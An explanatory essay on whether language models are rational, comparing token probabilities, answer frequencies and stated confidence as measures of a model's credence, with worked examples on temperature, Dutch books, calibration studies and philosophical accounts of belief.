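# Judging a language model's rationality by its single answers, its output distribution or its stated confidence

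## How a language model produces answers and confidence, and what coherence requires

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write answers by drawing from these probabilities one piece at a time, so the same question can get different answers. Philosophers and computer scientists have begun to ask whether such systems are rational, in the sense in which a person with contradictory beliefs is not. To test this, one could look at a single answer, the spread of answers over many tries, or the number the model gives when asked how sure it is. These often disagree, so the same model can pass a test of coherence on one and fail on another.

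### From scores to answers

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands, and computes a raw score for each one from all the text so far. A function called softmax turns these scores into token probabilities, which are positive and sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

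A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so "all" is chosen 44 times in 100 on average. The chosen token is added to the text, the model computes probabilities for the next one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate this with the question "Who directed Fight Club?" Sampling may return "David", and with "David" now in the text, the next draw may return "Fincher". The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. If "David" has probability 0.80 and "Fincher" after it has 0.98, the full name has probability 0.784.

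Developers can reshape the probabilities before the lottery with a setting called temperature, written T. Each token probability p goes up to the power 1/T, and the results are then renormalised so that they again sum to 1:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Textbooks usually put it differently, as dividing every raw score by T before softmax, but the two recipes give identical numbers.

Suppose a model asked "Did David Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.30, with no probability on any other reply. Temperature 1 leaves these numbers unchanged. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so 0.70 becomes 0.49 and 0.30 becomes 0.09, and dividing by their sum gives "yes" 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84. At temperature 2, "yes" falls to about 0.60. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software that offers the setting usually switches to greedy decoding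 (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*), and the answer is then "yes" with certainty. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, are the same in every case. Temperature 1 is arguably the neutral setting because it leaves the probabilities as training left them, though someone who only uses the model at another setting never sees that distribution.

The yes-or-no case is simpler than most because the answer is one token long. Temperature acts on each token separately, so lowering it does not in general favour the most probable whole answers, as Karan and Du (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Suppose an answer can begin with A, at 0.60, or with B, at 0.40, and that ten equally probable continuations follow A but only one follows B. The most probable complete answer is then the B answer, at 0.40 against 0.06 for each of the others. A temperature of 0.5 raises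 the probability of starting with A to 0.69, so the B answer drops to 0.31. Squaring the probabilities of the eleven complete answers and renormalising would instead raise the B answer to 0.82. The results differ because temperature renormalises at every token, while sharpening whole answers renormalises only once, at the end (*Power-SMC*, 2026). Favouring A is sensible if the ten A answers are one claim in ten wordings, but may not be if they make different claims.

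Greedy decoding should return the same text every time, and on a machine under full control it can. Commercial services still vary at temperature 0, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines why. As Hydari and Iqbal summarise it, a server processes each user's prompt in a batch with other people's, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware rounds its sums. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may then differ. It is therefore a slight simplification to speak of "the model's answer at temperature 0", especially for models that write at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small early differences in these models can grow into divergent lines of reasoning.

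### Reasoning text and further training

Many current models write out a stretch of reasoning before they answer. Hydari and Iqbal stress that this involves no hidden random search inside the network. The reasoning is a sequence of tokens like any other, and once written it is part of the text on which the answer depends. Two runs on one question can therefore reach different answers because they reasoned differently. In symbols, with r for a reasoning text:

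P(answer | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

Suppose that in seven runs out of ten the model's reasoning recalls the film correctly and "yes" ends up with a token probability of 0.99, while in the other three it confuses the film with another and "yes" ends up with 0.02. Over all runs, the probability of "yes" is 0.693 + 0.006, or about 0.70 again. But somebody who reads the token probability just before the answer sees 0.99 or 0.02, not 0.70. There are far too many possible reasoning texts to sum over, so in practice one estimates the 0.70 by running the model many times and counting the answers. Reading the first-token probabilities before any reasoning does not help either. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit that uses these probabilities, includes the caveat that they do not measure the probability of the answer line a reasoning model eventually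 produces.

What a language model's probabilities mean depends on how it was trained. In the first stage, pretraining, developers show the network enormous amounts of text and adjust its weights so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.36 if the model gave the true token 0.70 and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The result is a base model. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, that number estimates how text of this kind tends to continue, and the text includes fiction, jokes and mistakes. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and after that on human preferences between pairs of replies, which makes it more likely to produce the kinds of reply people preferred. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that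 this shifts the next-token probabilities from those the model learned from text to those that earn a higher reward, and that what people reward can include truthfulness. In their view, this bears on whether a model can have beliefs at all, and so fall under norms of rationality. After this further training, a probability of 0.70 does not mean quite the same thing as it does in a base model.

### Three ways to read a number off the model

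Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways, which Keeling and Street compare using *Fight Club* as an example.

**Token probability.** This method asks the model "Did David Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and reads the probability of "yes", here 0.70. Keeling and Street's version gives the model the statement that Fincher directed the film, followed by "True or False?", and reads the probability of "True". A related method, P(True), which *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes, gives the model its own earlier answer and takes the probability of "True" as its confidence in that answer. Answers of several tokens need a rule for combining the probabilities. The product penalises long answers, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean instead. For "David Fincher", whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.98, the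 geometric mean is 0.89 and the product is 0.78. All these methods require access to the model's probabilities, which not every company gives outsiders.

**Answer frequency.** This is the share of samples that give a particular answer when a model is asked the same question many times, each time in a fresh conversation. If 70 of 100 samples are "yes", the answer frequency of "yes" is 0.70. In Keeling and Street's example, a model that names Fincher in 95 of 100 trials has a confidence of about 95%, and one that names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times has a confidence of about 40%. The frequency is an estimate of the output distribution, the probabilities of all the answers the model could give to that prompt at that temperature. The estimate is rough when there are few samples. A model whose true probability of "yes" is 0.70 will give exactly seven "yes"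 answers in ten samples only about a quarter of the time, but in a hundred samples the count will usually fall within about five of 70. Changing the temperature changes the distribution being estimated. If the probability of "yes" is 0.70 at temperature 1, about 84 of a hundred samples would be "yes" at temperature 0.5. Under strict greedy decoding all hundred would agree, which would make the model look certain.

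A model's stated confidence is the confidence it reports when asked. Asked "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", it might write "75%". Kim and Kang's prompt asks for a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale ("Likely" means 0.6 to 0.7). In either format, the model samples its reply token by token, as it does all its text, so it might write "90%" if asked again. Stated confidence therefore has its own output distribution, and nothing in the way the model generates text forces it to match the token probability or the answer frequency.

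These three are easy to confuse because each is a number between 0 and 1 and people call them all "the model's confidence". In the example so far, the same weights have produced 0.70, 0.84, 0.99, 0.02 and 75% for one question about one film.

### What coherence asks for

Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1. A coherence norm requires a thinker's attitudes to fit together in a certain way, whatever the facts are. Four such norms recur in work on language models.

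Logical consistency concerns plain belief. Hofweber and colleagues give the simplest violation, which is believing both that Paris is in France and that it is not.

Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability. No credence may be below 0. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", must have credence 1. When two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their separate credences. It follows that the credences in a proposition and its negation must add up to 1, and that the credence in "it will rain and the match is off" cannot be higher than the credence in "it will rain".

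The best-known argument for the axioms is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee the agent a loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.70 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.40 that it will not, and considers a ticket's expected return a fair price for it. They pay a bookmaker $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and $0.40 for one that pays $1 if it stays dry. Each purchase is fair by their own credences, but exactly one ticket wins, so they spend $1.10, get back $1 and lose $0.10 whether or not it rains. If the two credences added up to less than 1, say 0.50 and 0.40, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from the agent for $0.90 and collect $1.

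More generally, any set of betting prices that breaks the axioms allows a Dutch book, and Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955 that prices which obey them do not, at least for finite sets of ordinary bets. The theorem's implications for rationality are less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists the obvious replies: an agent can refuse to bet, may never meet a clever bookmaker, and could even profit, since taking the other side of the same bets guarantees a win. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who originated the argument, took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency. On that reading, the ten-cent loss matters mainly because it shows that the person values at $1.10 a pair of tickets that is certain to pay $1.

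Bayesian updating governs how credences should change over time. When an agent learns evidence E, its new credence in a hypothesis H should equal its old credence in H given E, which is its old credence in "H and E" divided by its old credence in E. Failing to do this also exposes the agent to a sure loss, though the bookmaker has to spread the bets over time. Talbott (2001) works out a case, adapted here to weather, in which the agent loses two cents. Tonight the agent has a credence of 0.20 that the morning will be cloudy, and of 0.50 that it will rain if the morning is cloudy. If clouds do appear, however, the agent will raise its credence in rain to 0.60.

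- Tonight the bookmaker sells the agent, for $0.02, a ticket that pays $0.10 if the morning is cloudy.
- The bookmaker also buys from the agent, for $0.50, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains; the deal is off, with no money changing hands, if the morning is clear.
- If clouds do appear, the bookmaker sells the agent a $1 rain ticket for the new price of $0.60.

If the morning is clear, the agent loses $0.02. If it is cloudy, the two rain tickets cancel out whether or not it rains, at a cost of $0.10, and the cloud ticket brings in $0.08, so the agent again loses $0.02.

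A common norm for choice is that preferences should be transitive, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should also prefer tea to water. An agent with circular preferences might pay a little for each swap and end up with its original drink and less money.

A person can satisfy all of these norms and still be wrong. For example, assigning a probability of 0.10 to rain and 0.90 to no rain is coherent even when a storm is coming in. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is a separate standard, and a language model can do well on either while doing badly on the other.

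The norms also assume an agent that has one settled opinion on each matter at any given moment. That is a fair simplification for people, but a language model's opinion could be identified in several ways, and it is unclear which of them, if any, the norms should apply to. If the model that gives "yes" 0.70 at temperature 1 is asked the *Fight Club* question ten times, there is about a 97% chance that both "yes" and "no" turn up, and if each sample counts as a belief, the model contradicts itself. If the output distribution is what counts, 0.70 and 0.30 add up to 1 because softmax ensures it. Yet the axioms can still fail from one prompt to the next. A model may give "yes" 0.70 after "Will it rain tomorrow?" and 0.40 after "Will it stay dry tomorrow?", and a bookmaker could then sell it a pair of bets at those probabilities that loses money whatever the weather. The model's stated confidence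 in a claim and in its negation might add up to 1 in one pair of samples and not in another. A majority vote over the ten *Fight Club* answers would be "yes" about 85% of the time, but it would hide the contradiction between the samples.

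## Why token probabilities, answer frequencies and stated confidence disagree

Token probability, answer frequency and stated confidence often differ by more than sampling error because they don't all measure the same quantity. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating token probabilities and stated confidence as interchangeable, since either can match a model's accuracy when the other doesn't. More samples or fuller access to the model would remove only part of the disagreement. The rest comes from how models write answers and what developers train them to do. A gap between two of these measures is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a model is incoherent.

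### Reasoning comes between the question and the answer

When a model reasons before it answers, its final token probability depends on which reasoning text it happened to write, as the *Fight Club* example showed. Suppose that 60% of the reasoning texts lead to a "yes" at 0.95 and 40% to a "yes" at 0.10. Over many runs the answer frequency of "yes" settles at

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.61

No single run gives a final token probability of 0.61, the frequency of the answer across runs. Averaging the final token probabilities of many runs does recover it. But for the same precision, this still takes about three quarters as many runs as counting the answers, because about three quarters of the variance in the answers (0.173 out of 0.238) comes from which reasoning text the model writes.

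Reasoning can also push the final probability towards 1 without making the answer any better. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images by having a model reason and answer, then do both again with all the earlier text still in view. The answer's token probability reflected some uncertainty after the first round but was close to 1 after the second, although the model had become no more accurate. When the model was wrong, the final token probability tended to be higher the more often the reasoning text had mentioned the answer. A token probability read after reasoning thus depends heavily on how strongly the preceding text favours one answer, and a fluent argument can strongly favour a wrong one.

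When a model reasons before answering, the start of its reply can be a misleading guide to its answer. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee showed this by accident when they scored five small models on a four-option test by the first character of each reply. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, average accuracy appeared to fall from 0.80 to 0.14, below the 0.25 expected from guessing, because the replies now began with words like "The" or "Let". Accuracy returned to 0.81 when they added "Final answer:" to the end of the same reasoning texts and let the model write one letter.

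Some researchers try to track confidence through the whole text. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses one method that carries doubt about earlier steps forward, even where the next token has a high probability. Such methods require dividing the text into steps, but the boundaries between steps are not clearly marked, and a second run may take entirely different steps.

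### One answer, many wordings

A token probability belongs to a piece of text, while a question about the world concerns what the text means. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these replies have probabilities of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.20, and "Lyon" has the remaining 0.10. The most probable reply then has a probability of only 0.45, yet the model names Paris nine times in ten. To get from 0.45 to 0.90, one adds up the replies that mean the same thing:

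P(answer k | question) = Σ P(reply z | question), summed over all replies z that mean k

Researchers use the term "surface-form competition" for this splitting of probability among equivalent replies. In practice, one estimates the total probability of equivalent replies as an answer frequency, after grouping the samples by meaning. Different grouping rules can give different frequencies. Nakkiran and colleagues matched text patterns for short answers to maths problems and used a second language model for most other replies. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that it is unclear how to group a reply such as "probably heads" to a question about a coin.

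Wording also affects stated confidence. Kim and Kang gave models an answer and had them write only the probability that it was correct. Some questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia test that lists several accepted spellings for each answer. When the reference spelling differed from the first listed alternative, the models stated a confidence 0.152 higher on average for the reference spelling, though both were correct. The reference spelling is also much closer to what the models write themselves, so stated confidence may partly reflect how familiar the wording is.

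### What training rewards

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wagner and Abend argue that researchers should expect token probabilities to differ from the probabilities of events, because training has conflicting goals. Their example is a biased coin, say one that lands heads 60% of the time.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues text the way people write it should give "heads" whatever share the word has in such text, and writers may favour heads for reasons unrelated to the coin. A model that has to guess the next toss should always answer "heads", which is right 60% of the time, whereas sampling "heads" with probability 0.60 is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Rewarding correct guesses therefore pushes the token probability of "heads" towards 1. A model that has to report the odds should write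 "60%". The ideal token probability of "heads" thus depends on whether the model is continuing text or guessing, and it doesn't need to be 0.60 in either case.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and its penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in that text. Those frequencies can be a poor guide to the world. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. Training on example instructions keeps the same penalty but replaces ordinary text with replies chosen for being helpful. Training on rewards then scores single replies, so a model gets the highest average reward by giving the best reply every time. Developers add a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model, which keeps the probability of that reply below 1. The final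 probabilities are a compromise between how often people write something and how good a reply it makes.

Wagner and Abend argue that much of the literature on overconfident chatbots rests on a mistake. In an example they discuss, one model answers "When was Mark Bils born?" with only a date, and another gives the same date but adds that it is not sure. Other researchers had compared such hedges with the token probability of the answer and concluded that models describe their own uncertainty badly. Wagner and Abend reply that a model with no better candidate should write the same date every time, however unsure it is. The date can therefore have a token probability near 1 even when the model honestly says it is not sure, and they call it "a category error" to treat this difference as a calibration failure.

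*Express Your Doubts* recommends asking the model to write its probabilities out, which it calls second-order prediction. The argument is that if a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and the question is how probable heads is, "60%" is the best reply, so training a model to give the best reply also encourages it to report honest probabilities. The abstract on the conference's site calls this "the only theoretically sound method", but the full text also allows for a separate, specially trained probability estimator.

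Wagner and Abend concede that current models often report poorly calibrated numbers and that a written list of options and odds becomes unwieldy for long outputs. They think better training could fix these problems, while a lean towards "heads" in the token probabilities would persist unless developers changed the training data or the penalty. That reply assumes that training scores written probabilities for accuracy. If people prefer confident replies, rewards will teach a model to write "95%". The argument also concerns token probabilities in a model that has fully learned to give its best guess. Real models have not, and their token probabilities may still be quite informative about which answers are right, even if nobody should read them as probabilities.

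Games of chance allow a cleaner test because the correct odds are known. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts, five about actions such as rolling a die and five about picking an item at random from a set. They ran each prompt with and without an explicit cue such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Every prompt ended with "Respond only with the result", because extra words would have changed the token probabilities. Both models always gave a possible outcome, but their token probabilities consistently differed from the theoretical ones, which for a fair die are one in six for each face.

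A model asked to roll a die could put most of its probability on "4" and still write "one in six" when asked how likely a 4 is. The skewed distribution is a failure for someone who wants to simulate a die, but it is weaker evidence that the model has the odds wrong, because the prompt asks for one result and any face will do. Someone judging by token probabilities would call the model badly wrong about dice, while someone judging by stated confidence would call it right. Whether either number should count as the model's credence is a separate question.

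### Where the stated number comes from

Wagner and Abend's proposal makes it important to know how a model arrives at a stated confidence such as "75%". It might work out the number when asked, by going back over the question and its answer, or it might draw on an assessment it formed while answering. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to distinguish these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from the same company, whose activations (the internal numbers it computes at each token) they could read and overwrite.

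The prompt contained a question, the model's own short answer, a line break, some instructions and then a request to rate its confidence. A language model processes text from left to right, so at the line break it has not yet reached any mention of confidence. If the model computed its rating only when asked, changing the activations at the line break should not systematically shift the rating.

Adding a "high confidence" pattern of activations at the line break raised the model's confidence ratings, and adding a "low confidence" pattern lowered them. The same changes one token later had no effect. The researchers also took the activations at the line break from a question the model had rated with low confidence and put them into a run on a question it had rated with high confidence. The rating fell, even though the question and answer were the same. The reverse swap raised the rating, and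 swaps between two questions with similar ratings produced no such shift.

Kumaran and colleagues also cut the connections through which the network passes information between tokens. With a short prompt, blocking the last token before the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. Blocking it from drawing on the line break changed the rating in about 21%. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, which they think is probably because the information could reach the end through the hundred or so tokens in between. The evidence therefore suggests that the model forms its rating early and retrieves it later, though they describe this as the main route and don't rule out others.

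In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, stated confidence depended little on token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations after the answer explained 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, which determine its first token, left stated confidence unchanged. The assessment behind stated confidence is therefore largely separate from the process that chose the words. The main experiments suppressed written reasoning, but most of the pattern also appeared in Magistral Small, which reasons before answering.

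Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested on eight models whether stated confidence is an assessment of the chance that the answer is correct. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it, in which case a fictitious user would receive it, or reply "I don't know". The models were not told about this choice when they answered and rated their confidence.

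Kumaran then tested how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones, and answers the model kept from answers it withdrew. The test used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, or a kept answer than a withdrawn one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating format, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for predicting whether the model kept its answer than for predicting whether the answer was right. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two. In the models that answered without reasoning, token probabilities also predicted correctness better than confidence phrases did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65.

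Kumaran takes seriously the possibility that stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness, and that the model withdraws any answer whose stated confidence falls below a cut-off. Stated confidence would then predict withdrawal better than it predicts correctness, simply because it drives withdrawal. To test this, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that token probabilities could predict. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted withdrawal, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49.

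This shows that part of stated confidence carries over to the later decision but doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran interprets this part as readiness to commit, but an error in the model's first assessment that persisted into the second stage would produce the same result. Stated confidence is still related to correctness, since in every combination the models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones. Among models that reasoned first, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the token probability did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them. He attributes this to the problem described above, that a single token reflects only a small part of a reasoning model's uncertainty.

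*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small chat models, with three to nine billion parameters, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities is a much better guide to correctness.

Even a model with a good internal assessment still has to turn it into digits. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked the open model Qwen3-32B to classify the sentences of a standard sentiment test and to say how confident it was. It used only eight different numbers, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. Behind each rating, however, lies a whole distribution over the digits that the model could have written, and they used it to compute an expected rating:

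expected confidence = 10 × Σ d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Suppose the tens digit of a model's confidence rating is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The most likely rating is 95%, but the expected rating is 88 + 4.5 = 92.5%. This calculation treats the two digits as independent, which Merdjanovska and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. On the sentiment test, using expected ratings increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630. If the digit probabilities are hidden, one can average several ratings instead. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) averages the stated confidence of all the runs that reached the most common answer.

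### Which measure matches accuracy best

Since the measures differ, researchers have tried to find out which is best calibrated, usually by computing the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers by confidence into bins, usually ten, and find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.95 each and gets 75 right, its ECE is 0.20.

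Early comparisons contradicted one another. As Kim and Kang recount, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples. In 2024, Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. The models in those studies are now old, but the researchers' measurement methods may explain the contradictions as much as the models do.

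Kim and Kang tested how much an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. They had five open models answer questions from four tests, giving an answer and a stated confidence in the same response. They then measured the token probability of each answer, changing only the text before it and keeping the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict on correctness fixed. The average token confidence of the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Most of the change came from the instruction, which surface-form competition would explain. After a bare question, a chat model may well begin a full sentence, so a two-word answer gets little probability, while a prompt that asks only for a guess rules out most other replies.

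Changing the context moved the gap in ECE between stated and token confidence by 0.287 on average, compared with an average gap size of 0.304 after the bare question. In eight of the twenty settings, this reversed which measure was better calibrated. Part of the reason is that the token confidences were mostly too low after the bare question and too high in every setting after the original prompt. Lower confidences suit a model that is usually wrong. The token confidences were never better calibrated after the original prompt than after the bare question where accuracy was below one half, but they were in eight of the ten settings where it was above one half.

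The ranking of answers by token confidence also changed, which rescaling cannot undo. Token confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt, while stated confidence stayed at 0.702. Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral, and recommend measuring token probability in the prompt that produced the answer when a model judges its own answers. Their main experiments used models with seven to nine billion parameters and short answers without reasoning. The shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but its size may differ in models that reason at length.

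Token confidence depends on its definition even when the context is fixed. On a multiple-choice question, it can be the raw probability of the chosen letter, or that probability divided by the total probability of all the valid letters, which excludes stray words. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, this choice alone changed the ECE by 0.149 on average. The largest change was from 0.891 to 0.066, for one model on one test.

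Some gaps are too wide for such choices to explain. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the five main models in the audit answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, had an ECE of 0.085 by token probability and 0.625 by stated confidence. Stated confidence was still too high when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. On four easier tests, though, the difference in ECE between the two measures was mostly close to zero or varied in direction across models. The MMLU-Pro results therefore don't show that stated confidence is always the worse measure, or that these models are overconfident on everything. Sometimes a model gave no usable number. With one rewording of the prompt, Mistral-7B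 produced a readable confidence for only 0.2% of the items in a sentiment test.

When few answers are sampled, how answer frequency ranks against other confidence measures can depend on how the evaluation curve is drawn. Merdjanovska and colleagues sampled four answers per item, so the share that agree can only be 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They scored each measure by how much accuracy improves as the least confident answers are discarded, which for answer frequency gives a curve with only a few points. When they joined the points with straight lines, answer frequency came first of five methods, at 0.808. When they used steps instead, it came last, at 0.683, while the score for token probabilities did not change. Steps are the correct choice, because straight lines give credit for cut-offs between the points, which nobody could choose.

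With more samples, answer frequency can closely match accuracy, at least in base models. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations of models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on two tests of maths and two of factual knowledge. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. Among questions where the most common answer had a 70% share, it was right about 70% of the time.

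Nobody trained these models to be calibrated in this sense, so the result needs explaining. Suppose that on questions where a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70%, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from that answer on all such questions would lower the model's average training penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower the penalty. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn. On their account, an improvement is easy to learn when the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first token. In one check, they trained small add-ons to predict this distribution for base models of various sizes. Models whose answer distributions were easier to predict were also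 better calibrated.

This result can be reconciled with Wagner and Abend's view that the frequencies of text are a poor guide to the world, because the prompts included five solved examples and the natural continuation of a list of solved questions is another correct answer. A model that is unsure between Paris and Lyon predicts an answer key best by giving each city the probability that it is correct. The two papers agree that later training can worsen calibration. Many chat models in the experiments were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and the version trained on example replies, which keeps the pretraining penalty, were better calibrated than the version further trained on preferences between pairs of replies.

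Reasoning worsened calibration even in base models, as the theory predicts, because a model can't predict its final answer to a maths problem before working through it. Base models that reasoned were underconfident on the maths tests. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often had only a weak plurality. A "yes" given in 61% of runs, as in the example above, might therefore be right nearly every time on questions of that kind. Chat models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder competition problems, so no single correction can convert answer frequency into the probability of being right.

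## Which measure, if any, is the model's degree of belief

Calibration can't settle which measure, if any, is a model's credence. A weather forecaster who is always too sure of rain still has credences, though they are poorly calibrated, and a statistician could attach perfectly calibrated probabilities to the same forecasts without those probabilities being the forecaster's credences. Choosing among token probability, answer frequency and stated confidence requires an account of what a credence is and whether a language model has any.

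Many researchers don't choose among these measures. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, treats token probabilities, the stability of answers over repeated samples and stated confidence all as proxies for what a model believes. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully defines a model's confidence in an answer as its credence that the answer is correct. It counts all wordings of a question as one question, and treats anything researchers can compute as an estimator of that credence. The measures could then disagree because some of them are bad estimators. But the definition assumes that the model has a credence to estimate.

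### Whether a model has beliefs at all

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish two ways of failing to be rational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break norms of rationality that apply to them, while a toaster is arational because those norms don't apply to it. A language model that gives contradictory answers is irrational only if the norms apply to it.

Hofweber and colleagues think it is too quick to argue that models have beliefs because they know that Paris is the capital of France and knowing something means believing it. People can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. A belief has to be an internal state that represents the world, and they grant for the sake of argument that models have such states. It also has to be correct or mistaken depending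 on whether it is true. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not.

By this test, the internal states of a base model are not beliefs. Pretraining adjusts them to predict text, so a state serves its purpose if it helps with prediction, whether or not it is true. The same goes for any picture of the world that the model builds, since a false but simpler picture might predict the text better. There is also no reason to require a base model to be consistent. Unlike the world people learn from, its training text is full of contradictions, and a model that captured this text well would contradict itself too.

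Further training that rewards truthful replies may make truth part of the standard of correctness for the internal states that produce those replies, and these states can then be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting the model to the world through a camera, or training it on text selected for being true, could have the same result. They conclude that base models are generally arational, while models trained for truthfulness fall under the same coherence norms as people.

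They concede that human raters reward what seems true to them, which may not be a close enough connection to truth. A second difficulty is that their test makes belief depend on a model's history, because it distinguishes text selected for its truth from text that merely happens to be true. If two developers trained identical networks on identical text, only the one who chose the text because it was true would have a model with beliefs. Anyone who thinks that beliefs depend on how a system works now will find that hard to accept.

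Keeling and Street are less sure that models have credences. They argue that scientists who attribute confidence to a model generally mean that it literally has a mental state of the same kind as a human credence, and that this state helps cause its behaviour. Many of these scientists want to build honest models, and they recognise that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, without reporting any confidence of its own. Many economists understand credences as a convenient summary of an agent's choices, but such a summary would give no insight into how the model works.

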